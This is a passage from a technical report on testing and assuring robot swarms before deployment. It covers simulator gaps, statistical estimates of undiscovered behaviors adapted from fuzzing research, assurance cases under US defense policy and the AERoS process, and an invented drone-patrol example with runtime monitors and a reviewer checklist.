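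With seven robots, the simulator was too optimistic, the opposite of what happened with the Flockbots. This may be because the 2025 simulations approximated robots that sense and react continuously, whereas the 2023 simulator included the measured delay and exaggerated the errors in movement and sensing. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that every simulator described as using RSRS errs in the same direction.

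Measurements can replace some of the judgment by eye. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, a group in Montreal ran the same code on tabletop robots, small drones and human-scale mobile robots. They tracked the robots with cameras and measured whether each swarm moved mainly toward and away from its center or around it. Cyclic pursuit and a behavior called "fireworks", in which the robots move outward and back, kept their defining structure on all three platforms.

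One cycle of the fireworks behavior took 7.6 seconds on the large ground robots and 26.9 seconds on the drones. The program counts control steps instead of seconds, and a cycle took about 158 steps on both, but the ground robots ran 21 steps per second and the drones only 5.9. A behavior map that measures time in steps would not show this difference.

Numerical tests still require someone to choose a measure and a threshold. During the pursuit, the drones' paths formed a circle, but their rotation score of 0.45 was too low to count as milling under the cut-offs for golden shiners. Four to six robots have a polarization of about 0.4 by chance alone, so the researchers compared each recording with 200 copies in which they had shifted and rotated every robot's velocities independently.

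### Looking for what the simulator left out

The HeRo+ trials checked whether behaviors found in simulation were artifacts of the simulator, but did not search for behaviors that the simulation had missed. The researchers did not run the 30 controllers that looked incoherent in the measured simulator, although friction or jams could have made some of them produce a recognizable pattern on real robots. Running each for one minute would have taken half an hour, plus time to reset the robots. Testing a random sample of other controllers would have widened the check.

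The study also counts failed attempts without cataloging what the swarm did in them. Seven controllers from the measured simulator failed at least once before working, and three failed every time. If those three had three attempts each, the robots failed to produce the expected behavior at least 16 times.

The size of the arena limits which behaviors even a thorough search could find. The laser sensor's 2 m range exceeds the arena's length, so distance rarely stopped one robot from seeing another. In a warehouse, robots could lose sight of the group and form patterns that cannot occur in this arena. Jin and colleagues ran only eight real e-pucks, so they did not check their simulated results for larger swarms on hardware.

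In the TurboPi experiments described in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), a faulty robot led the researchers to a behavior they say they would have missed without physical experiments. The robot kept failing to detect the one in front of it, drifted inward and broke up the ring, which then had to form again. This prompted the researchers to simulate a ring in which one robot ran a different controller. When that controller made the robot turn on the spot whenever it saw no others, the robot moved to the center and the others circled it, forming a bull's-eye.

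Safety software can also change how a swarm behaves. In the 2026 trials for *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, TurtleBot 4 robots had a built-in protection layer that the simulator lacked. This layer made them slow down, turn away or stop farther from one another than in simulation, which helped the real robots do better than the simulated ones in a task that rewarded controlled speed. The researchers also report that one controller trained for dispersion produced something like aggregation on the real robots. They do not attribute this to the protection layer, since robots in the dispersion task seldom met.

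## Estimating how many behaviors the search has missed

A search can also miss behaviors that its simulator can produce. Suppose novelty search finds eight behaviors in its first 20 generations and nothing new in the next 30. Other behaviors may still exist but be rare, or come from controllers the search no longer samples. The descriptor may also have failed to distinguish a new pattern from an old one.

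Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. A week without a crash does not show that the program cannot crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is like a captured insect, and each distinct path through the program's code is like a species. Ecologists have formulas for estimating how much a survey has missed, and Böhme applied them to software.

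His main example was a week-long test of an image library with a fuzzer called AFL. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how many paths remain, because it depends on a single gap, which may be unusually long or short. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but the ecologists' formula put the average wait for the next one at about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the latest discovery was only 31 seconds old, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes.

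The number of unseen behaviors, the probability that the next run shows one, and the harm it would do are separate quantities. A thousand unseen behaviors that each occur once in a billion runs would together appear in only one run in a million, while a single unseen behavior could appear in 1% of runs. The harm from that behavior could range from a slightly uneven ring to a blocked fire exit.

### When a named behavior never appears

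The calculation for repeated runs of one controller also works in reverse. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent runs all miss a behavior, to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the behavior's probability:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 5,000 runs shows a behavior, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its probability per run at 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A more common behavior would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing.

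A bound this low can still leave a lot of risk, because at a rate of 0.06%, the behavior would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 missions. If the 5,000 runs used randomly chosen controllers, the percentage is a share of the possible controllers instead of missions. In the mixed-swarm study by Mattson and colleagues, 0.06% of the possible swarms is about 113 million.

The bound also requires someone to check every run. Mattson and colleagues labeled only the 20 cluster centers in each archive of 5,000. If they had instead labeled 20 randomly chosen runs and not seen the behavior, the bound would have been 14%. When the behavior appears once in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If engineers then change the controller, they have to start counting again.

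The tester must also define the behavior before looking at the results. The rule of three does not work for "any behavior we have not seen", because such behaviors have zero occurrences by definition. Suppose a swarm has 1,000 equally common behaviors and a researcher observes 100 runs, which show about 95 different behaviors. The rule would put the chance that the next run shows a new one at no more than 3%, but the true chance is about 90%.

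### Estimating what nobody has named

The Good-Turing estimate is designed for this case. It uses f₁, the number of behaviors that appeared exactly once:

probability that the next run shows an unseen behavior ≈ f₁/n

In the example, about 91 behaviors would appear exactly once in the 100 runs, so the estimate is 91%, close to the true value. This works because any of the runs could have come last, and the last run is a discovery only if its behavior appears in none of the others. The share of runs whose behavior appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next run is a discovery.

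Böhme points out that this probability is also an upper bound on the risk of an unseen failure, because an unseen failure is one kind of unseen behavior. This holds only if the labels distinguish failures from harmless behavior. If a cluster of robots blocks a doorway and the tester labels it "aggregation", the failure will be counted as a behavior already seen. Böhme avoided this problem by recording both the path each input took and whether it crashed the program.

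A run that shows several new behaviors should count only once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) count the runs that contain at least one behavior seen nowhere else, and divide by n. They tested this on fuzzers that choose inputs without learning from earlier ones. In a 24-hour test of a font library, only 59 inputs accounted for all 425 pieces of code that ran exactly once. When the fuzzer tried the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code, close to the predicted 59. The method is less reliable when counts are small. Six hours into a test of another library, it predicted nine discoveries and the fuzzer made one.

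To estimate the number of behaviors, ecologists use a formula called Chao1. It adds f₂, the number of behaviors that appeared exactly twice, and S, the number of different behaviors seen:

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

The Chao1 formula is accurate on average when all behaviors are about equally common. If some are much rarer than others, they contribute little to f₁ and f₂, and the estimate tends to be too low. Researchers therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound, although the estimate from a particular sample can be too high. No sample can give an upper bound on the number of behaviors, because there could always be more that are too rare to appear in the sample.

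In 160 random samples from Mattson and Brown's two-sensor robots, the concave path appeared once and the nested cycle twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample shows an unseen behavior is therefore 1/160, or about 0.6%. A behavior with that probability needs 478 samples for a 95% chance of appearing, and 160 samples would miss it 37% of the time. With eight labels in total, including "random", Chao1 gives about 8.5, which suggests that the samples missed about half a behavior.

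This calculation is only an illustration, because the published averages account for only 12.8 of the 16 samples in each batch, leaving 32 of the 160 samples unaccounted for. If two of those each showed a pattern found in no other sample, the Good-Turing estimate would triple to 1.9%. Mattson and Brown say they would need a more thorough search to be confident that only eight behaviors exist.

They also drew 160 samples after filtering out unpromising controllers. The concave path did not appear, and every behavior that did appear occurred at least twice, so the Good-Turing estimate for this set is zero. That estimate is too low if any of the remaining controllers can produce the concave path. To avoid estimates of zero, Lee and Böhme set f₁, the number of behaviors seen exactly once, to 1 when it would otherwise be 0.

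### Why the formulas fail on a novelty archive

These formulas assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Novelty search breaks both assumptions. Children tend to resemble their parents, so a behavior that has appeared once may soon appear several times. This lowers f₁ and makes the search look more complete than it is. But novelty search also gives repeated behaviors low scores, so a behavior that is easy to produce may appear only once, which raises f₁. The estimate of missed behaviors could therefore be too high or too low.

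A MAP-Elites grid has a different problem because it stores only one controller per cell. If each cell counts as a behavior, every behavior appears exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%.

Cluster centers are unsuitable too. In the mixed-swarm study, only one behavior, "perimeter", appeared at exactly one of the 2,160 cluster centers, so the formula would give 0.05%. But the centers are not independent, because Mattson and colleagues clustered each archive in three ways. Clustering also favors typical runs over rare ones.

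Many fuzzers, including AFL, also learn as they search, by keeping inputs that reach new code and mutating them. Böhme judged in 2018 that the ecologists' formulas worked reasonably well despite this adaptive bias, but his own example gives some reason for doubt. After 24 hours, AFL had found 98% of the paths it could reach by the formula's estimate, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the true share at 24 hours was at most about 94%.

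A later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn. The chance of finding a particular error grows as the fuzzer learns, so counts from earlier runs understate that chance. A tester who relies on these estimates may stop a test that should run orders of magnitude longer.

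Their paper also introduced corrected estimates. One method keeps separate counts for each stored input and weights them by how often the fuzzer chooses that input for mutation. Novelty search might need similar counts for each parent controller. Even then, the result would predict what the search is likely to find next, not what a deployed swarm is likely to do.

It is still unclear how much of the error comes from adaptive search. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones, and to test the formulas on artificial programs where the true total is known. Swarm researchers could run a similar test by labeling every run in the full grid of one-sensor controllers, then checking how well the formulas estimate the total number of behaviors from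 a novelty archive.

### How labels change the estimate

The estimates also depend on what counts as a separate behavior. Suppose 1,000 independent runs produce 600 rings, 300 clusters, 97 dispersals, two lines and one figure eight. The table shows how labeling the same recordings differently changes the estimates.

| Labels | Behaviors seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Good-Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
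| Original five | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.5 |
| Clockwise and counterclockwise rings split | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 6.5 |
| Seven odd dispersals each given a name | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0.8% | 44 |
| Line and figure eight merged | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Splitting or merging rare behaviors can change the estimate greatly, while splitting a common one barely affects it. A tester who wants a low estimate could merge the figure eight with the lines after seeing the results. Testers who honestly disagree about labels could also get very different estimates.

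Fixing the labels in advance prevents such changes, but the list needs an "other" category and a rule for using it. For example, two people could watch each unusual run separately and call it new if either cannot match it to a written description. The rule of three depends less on how behaviors are named when the event is measurable, such as "at least three robots block the doorway for more than 30 seconds".

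### Search first, then sample

A search is good at finding rare behaviors, and an independent sample is good at measuring how often they occur. A tester can combine them in five steps:

1. Use novelty search or MAP-Elites to find as many behaviors as possible, and list them.
2. Write down the labels, the rule for "other" and the events that would count as harmful.
3. Choose the number of runs from the highest acceptable probability. To show that a behavior occurs in less than 0.1% of runs, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without it.
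4. Run the chosen controller that many times, drawing the starting positions, number of robots, faults and surroundings afresh from the expected conditions of use. If the operator will switch between controllers, draw the controllers and switches in the expected proportions too.
5. Label every run, and report the search and the sample separately.

The search makes the sample more informative because it produces the list of behaviors before sampling begins. A run that matches nothing on the list is therefore an event defined in advance, and the rule of three applies to it. If all 3,000 runs match the list, the probability that a run produces an unlisted behavior is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If two runs do not match, they are direct evidence that the search missed something, and the best estimate of that probability is 0.07%, with an upper bound of about 0.2%.

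A behavior that appears in the search but not in the sample stays in the report, with an upper bound of 0.1% on its probability. Adding the search runs to the sample would bias the estimate, because the search favors unusual behavior. The bound holds only for the conditions sampled. If the tester drew each robot's faults independently, 3,000 runs without the behavior are weak evidence about how often it occurs when faults share a cause.

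None of these counts measures harm. For a related problem in software testing, *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate how likely a program's outputs are to differ by more than a test has already found. A tester might apply this method to how long a swarm's robots block a doorway, but it cannot estimate a kind of harm that nobody measured.

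### When to stop

The search and the sample need different stopping rules. A search can stop when new discoveries take too long. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Such a rule limits the time spent searching but doesn't show that the search is complete.

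Attanayake and colleagues are testing a proposal to wait until the number of behaviors seen once (f₁) equals the number seen twice (f₂) before trusting an estimate of the total. If a swarm had 1,000 equally common behaviors, this would happen after about 2,000 random runs, with about 135 behaviors still unseen, so the proposal is to make an estimate at that point and keep searching. Small samples can meet the condition by chance. For example, the 160 two-sensor samples meet it with one behavior seen once and one seen twice.

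The tester should fix the number of runs in the independent sample in advance. The Good-Turing estimate fluctuates, so a tester who stops as soon as it falls below a target is likely to stop when it is too low.

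## Using a behavior map as evidence before deployment

An assurance case has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants a reviewer to accept, such as "the robots will not block the fire exit". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence supports the claim, and the conditions are the circumstances in which that reasoning holds, for example with five robots on a dry, level floor.

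A behavior map should be part of the evidence, but how much weight it deserves depends on the claim. If the map includes a behavior in which the robots cluster in front of the exit, it is strong evidence against the claim that they never will. If it includes no such behavior, it is only weak evidence for the claim, because the search may have missed one.

### What the US Department of Defense requires

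The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "rigorous" verification and validation, along with realistic testing. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does its job in the real world. Together with training and tactics, these checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon.

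Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes in an annotated copy of the directive that this phrase replaced the word "ensure" and calls it a softer requirement. Searches and random samples fit the softer wording better because they can only raise confidence.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), senior officials must, with some exceptions, approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A simulated behavior map could exist at that stage, before there is a finished swarm to test. Humans must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as an unarmed surveillance swarm.

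Two other Department of Defense documents deal with testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. The guidebook's foreword lists runtime assurance, continuous testing, adversarial testing and "cognitive instrumentation". Neither this list nor the directive's policy statement mentions a search of behavior space. Adversarial testing is the closest technique listed, and a developer could submit a map of failure scenarios under that heading.

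The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September 2026, so developers should check which version is in force before citing the 2023 text. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

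### AERoS, stage by stage

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out a process for building a safety case for a swarm. They adapted it from AMLAS, a guide to the assurance of machine learning, because the existing ISO robot standards cover individual robots but not hazards that arise from the group. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets in a public cloakroom.

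AERoS has six stages. Each produces evidence and a piece of argument, which the team draws as a diagram linking claims to evidence. Together, the six pieces form the safety case. AERoS does not mention behavior maps, but a map could contribute at every stage.

In stage 1, the team describes the robots, their surroundings and their job, identifies hazards and sets safety requirements for the swarm as a whole. One hazard in the cloakroom is robots blocking a critical path. A map over controllers could help the team identify more hazards before anyone has chosen a controller.

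Stage 2 turns the hazards into measurable limits. For example, robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a visitor, and when nothing is broken, the swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 m/s. A scenario map could show early which limits the swarm is likely to exceed.

Some of the example limits need more work. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in hard collisions when 10% of the robots lose all communication. If the normal rate is one collision a day, detecting an increase that small would take about eight million simulated days with the fault and another eight million without it. Another limit requires that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site, so in a swarm of ten or fewer, no robot could stand still there.

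Stage 3 requires test data that match the intended use, cover the expected faults and surroundings, and include the same number of runs for every environment. A search breaks the last requirement by design, so its runs cannot replace a balanced set of tests. The behavior descriptor belongs in this stage's log of sensing and measurement assumptions.

In stage 4, designers create the controller and test how well it performs. Abeywickrama and colleagues allow hand-written, nature-inspired or evolved controllers. A MAP-Elites repertoire would supply candidates, and the team would record in the development log why it chose one.

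Stage 5 checks the chosen controller against each safety requirement, using a method that depends on the requirement. Physical or simulated tests suit a faulty wheel because its physics is hard to model, while probabilistic analysis suits a limit on how long robots stand still. The worst scenarios from a map would be added to the test cases.

In stage 6, the team installs the controller on the real swarm, records the expected differences between testing and reality, and runs trials in which someone can shut down every robot. The record should also include mapped behaviors that fail on hardware and behaviors that appear only on hardware.

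Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet worked one example through all six stages.

### One fire exit, checked in several ways

In a follow-up in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one requirement from the cloakroom in detail. Five robots, each 25 cm across, looked for three carriers in a room 3.7 m square and took them to a delivery area along one wall. The robots were not allowed to enter a red zone of 85 by 185 cm around the fire exit.

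The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build mathematical models for PRISM, a model checker. A model checker explores every state a model can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a stated rule. If it finds one that does, it returns the sequence of states that led to it.

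All the methods found that robots entered the red zone. They disagreed about how often.

| Source | Share of states or time with a robot in the red zone |
|---|---|
| Model built from the simple simulator | 7% |
| Model built from the detailed simulator | 23% |
| Physical robots | 37% |

The last figure comes from only five trials, and the cameras lost track of the robots 10% to 21% of the time. Even so, the difference between the models shows how much a formal result depends on the data used to build the model. PRISM examined each model exhaustively, but neither model matched how the robots behaved in the room.

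The violation was easy to predict because the robots moved at random and had no rule that kept them away from the exit. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor, so at least one of five randomly scattered robots would be inside it about 46% of the time. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon that the robots avoid.

### How a map can strengthen a case

One hazardous run proves that the controller can produce the hazard in that simulator under those conditions. The proof holds even if the search was poor and the descriptor badly chosen, because a reviewer can check it by replaying the run.

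The developer may object that the run is a simulation artifact or that its scenario could never arise. This limits the finding but does not refute it, because the developer still has to show which part of the simulator is wrong or which condition is impossible. Replaying the run on hardware can often settle the dispute.

A map can also reveal a missing requirement. In the 2024 cloakroom study, PRISM showed that the simulated robots were more often avoiding one another than searching for or moving carriers. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. A swarm in livelock could still meet the adaptability requirements in AERoS, which limit only how many robots stand still and for how long. A behavior map with completed deliveries as one axis would show which swarms keep moving but deliver little.

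A careful hazard analysis would sometimes find such gaps without thousands of simulations. Even with a map, somebody has to recognize that a harmless-looking ring of robots is dangerous when it forms in front of a door. None of the swarm discovery studies described earlier turned a discovered behavior into a safety requirement, so this benefit is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

The case for using maps as a source of tests is stronger. Abeywickrama and colleagues want tests to find defects, be few in number, use resources efficiently and remain useful when the system changes. Stored failures do well on the first three criteria but less well on the fourth, because a revised controller may pass the stored scenario and fail in a slightly different one. Testers should therefore run mutated copies of the stored scenarios as well as the originals.

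Maps can also supply patterns for a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the swarm during a mission and triggers a response when a pattern appears. Vega and Nowzari define a group behavior as a region in a space of measured values, and a swarm can enter and leave that region during a run. A monitor could compute the same values in flight and raise an alarm when they enter a dangerous region. But measuring the shape of a whole swarm requires every robot's position, and each robot has information only about its neighbors. A ground station could collect the positions, but not from robots whose radios have failed, so monitors for swarm-level patterns are least dependable during communication faults.

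### Objections to relying on a map

The most serious objection is that no search can prove its map is complete. Developers can respond by using an independent random sample to put an upper bound on how often a behavior occurs. This bound can support a claim such as "in less than 0.1% of missions", but a claim that the behavior never occurs needs a proof or a physical barrier.

A descriptor may also assign the same values to a dangerous behavior and a harmless one. Measuring each hazard directly in every run, for example by recording the smallest distance between robots, solves this problem, but only for hazards that someone has already identified.

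Behavior maps offer only partial help with unnamed hazards. In one of the self-organizing maps that Jesus and Kuckling trained, aggregation, dispersion and jittery random motion were mixed together in the middle. A reviewer could have a person watch extra runs from such mixed regions. But the regions show confusion only among behaviors the researchers included, so an unknown behavior could still go unnoticed.

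Simulator error is harder to address. Hardware trials can confirm a hazard, as five trials did in the cloakroom, but a few successful trials provide little evidence about rare failures. Reviewers also cannot assume that simulators err on the side of caution, since the detailed cloakroom simulator understated the time in the red zone.

Another objection is that the share of search runs that end badly is not a failure rate. A developer can fully answer it by estimating failure rates only from the random sample.

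Finally, two people may give the same behavior different names. Defining behaviors by measurable thresholds reduces this problem. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but a reviewer can inspect and challenge them. That is enough for a safety requirement, but not for a claim to have found every kind of behavior, which still depends on the labels.

### What other methods can establish

| Method | Claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
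|---|---|---|
| Behavior map | The swarm can do this under these conditions | A simulator that is right about this run |
| Formal verification | No reachable state of the model breaks the rule, or the model breaks it with a calculated probability | A model that matches the swarm |
| Statistical testing | The event occurs in less than a stated share of missions, with stated confidence | Tests drawn from the real conditions of use |
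| Runtime monitoring | If this condition arises, the swarm detects it and responds in time | Working sensors and a safe response |

Of the four, only formal verification can support a claim that a behavior never occurs, and only for a model of the swarm. Models of large swarms also have to omit detail. In the cloakroom model, a robot can be searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off, or avoiding a collision during any of these three activities, which makes six states. Tracking 20 robots separately would give 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, combinations of states.

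Abeywickrama and colleagues instead count how many robots are in each state, which leaves 53,130 combinations for 20 robots. But the counts do not show where individual robots are, so such a model is not enough to prove that drones stay 2 m apart.

Runtime monitoring can protect against behaviors missing from the map if the hazard is measurable and the drones have time to react. For example, a monitor that measures the distance between two drones works whether or not anyone predicted the pattern that brought them together.

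### An illustrative case with 20 drones

In this invented example, twenty unarmed quadcopters watch a port for 30 minutes at a time, ten times a day. All run the same fixed controller and exchange positions with their neighbors by radio. The swarm is meant for use in wind of up to 8 m/s, with at most two failed drones and nobody trying to interfere.

The developer runs MAP-Elites over scenarios, with wind speed and the number of failed drones as the axes. After 50,000 simulated flights, two drones come within 2 m of each other in 14 of the stored scenarios. The developer replays these and traces nine to drones that relied on the last known position of a neighbor whose radio had failed, and the other five to drones bunching together in gusts.

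After the developer changes the controller, none of the 14 scenarios fails, and a fresh search finds no close approaches. But a person watching the new flights notices a rotating ring above the port's helipad. No requirement had ruled this out, so the developer adds one.

| Claim | Evidence from the map | Gap | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones come within 2 m in less than 0.1% of flights | Two causes found and fixed | Undiscovered causes and simulator error | A random sample, measured flights and a distance monitor |
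| Every part of the port gets a visit at least every five minutes | The longest gap found for each wind speed and number of failures | Worse cases that the search missed | A random sample and real flights with two drones switched off |
| The drones never leave the permitted airspace | No violation found | A search cannot prove "never" | A separate boundary system on each drone, with verified logic and tests of lost positioning |
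| The drones do not gather over the helipad | A ring found in simulation, which led to this requirement | No evidence yet that a fix works | A changed controller, a new search and a new sample |
| An operator can land the swarm within 60 seconds | A list of patterns from which to start the test | Collisions during landing and lost commands | Landing trials from every pattern, with radio faults |

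For the first claim, the developer simulates 3,000 independent flights and sees no close approach. With 95% confidence, the chance of a close approach is therefore at most 0.1% per flight. At ten flights a day, this bound still allows an average of one close approach every 100 days, and the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Sixty real flights also have no close approaches. By themselves, they only put an upper bound of about 5% on the chance of a close approach, so the developer mainly uses them to check the simulator. The developer simulates each flight with the same wind and starting positions and finds that the real drones came up to 0.9 m closer together than the simulated ones.

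To allow for this error, the developer recounts the 3,000 simulated flights with a limit of 2.9 m. Six fall below it, which gives an estimate of 0.2% and an upper bound of about 0.4%. The claim now lacks support, although no simulated flight broke the original limit. The margin may need to be wider still, because 0.9 m is only the largest error in 60 flights.

One remedy is a monitor that makes drones brake when they come too close. Suppose two drones fly toward each other at 5 m/s each, react after 0.3 seconds and brake at 5 m/s². Each travels 1.5 m before braking and 2.5 m while braking, or 4 m in total. To keep them 2 m apart, the monitor has to act when they are 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 m apart.

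The map's stored flights include ordinary patrols in which drones pass 7 m apart, and the monitor would interrupt these. At 3 m/s the braking distance is shorter, so the monitor can wait until the drones are 5.6 m apart. But slower drones take longer to revisit each part of the port, so the second claim needs new evidence.

The landing claim also needs care, because an order to land switches the drones to another behavior. Drones that descend together from a tight cluster could collide. The robots used by Mattson and colleagues have an emergency stop for the whole swarm, but it depends on their connection to a central server. Flying drones also need a safe response for when the connection fails, since they cannot safely switch off their motors in midair.

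### Changes that invalidate the map

The braking monitor is new software, so the existing map no longer describes the swarm. Even a change of settings can alter a swarm's behavior. When Kumar and colleagues blended the settings of two boids swarms, the result resembled neither original.

A new sensor changes which neighbors a robot responds to, and therefore which patterns the swarm can form. With a longer sensing range, drones that used to ignore one another may cluster, so a longer range is not necessarily safer.

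Adding or removing robots can also change the swarm's behavior, as when six TurboPi robots held a stable ring and seven did not. It can change the requirement too, since the AERoS limit on stationary robots allows one in a swarm of 20 and none in a swarm of ten.

The port case assumes that nobody interferes. An opponent who jams the radios or chases the drones into one corner creates scenarios the map doesn't cover, and one who learns from earlier flights can make even an updated map obsolete.

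After any change, the developer should first rerun the stored failures and mutated copies of them, which takes little time. Even if the swarm passes, the developer needs a new random sample to restore the old statistical bound. If the change affects how the robots sense, move or interact, or if the opponents change, the developer also needs to run a new search. A swarm with monthly software updates needs its own evidence checked every month, separately from the annual review of the weapons directive that the White House ordered.

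### What a reviewer should demand to see

- The exact claim that each piece of map evidence supports, with its conditions of use and a measurable limit.
- The versions of the controller, robot and simulator behind the map, and a list of everything that has changed since.
- The descriptor and distance measure, with examples of behaviors that they fail to distinguish.
- The size of the search, its random seeds and enough data to replay any run that the reviewer picks.
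- Every hazardous run, including those the developer considers unrealistic, with its cause and the reason for any dismissal.
- A separate random sample, with its size fixed in advance and every run checked for the named hazards and for unlisted behavior.
- Hardware trials that include randomly chosen scenarios, with a description of what the swarm did in each failed attempt.
- Tests of the monitors and the emergency stop from every mapped pattern, with late and lost radio messages.
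- The name of the person who can ground the swarm, and the events that oblige them to do so.

The reviewer should also have a second team spend a fixed time, such as one day, searching the same simulator with a different descriptor. If that team finds a new hazard, the developer has to explain why the first search missed it and search again before asking for approval.
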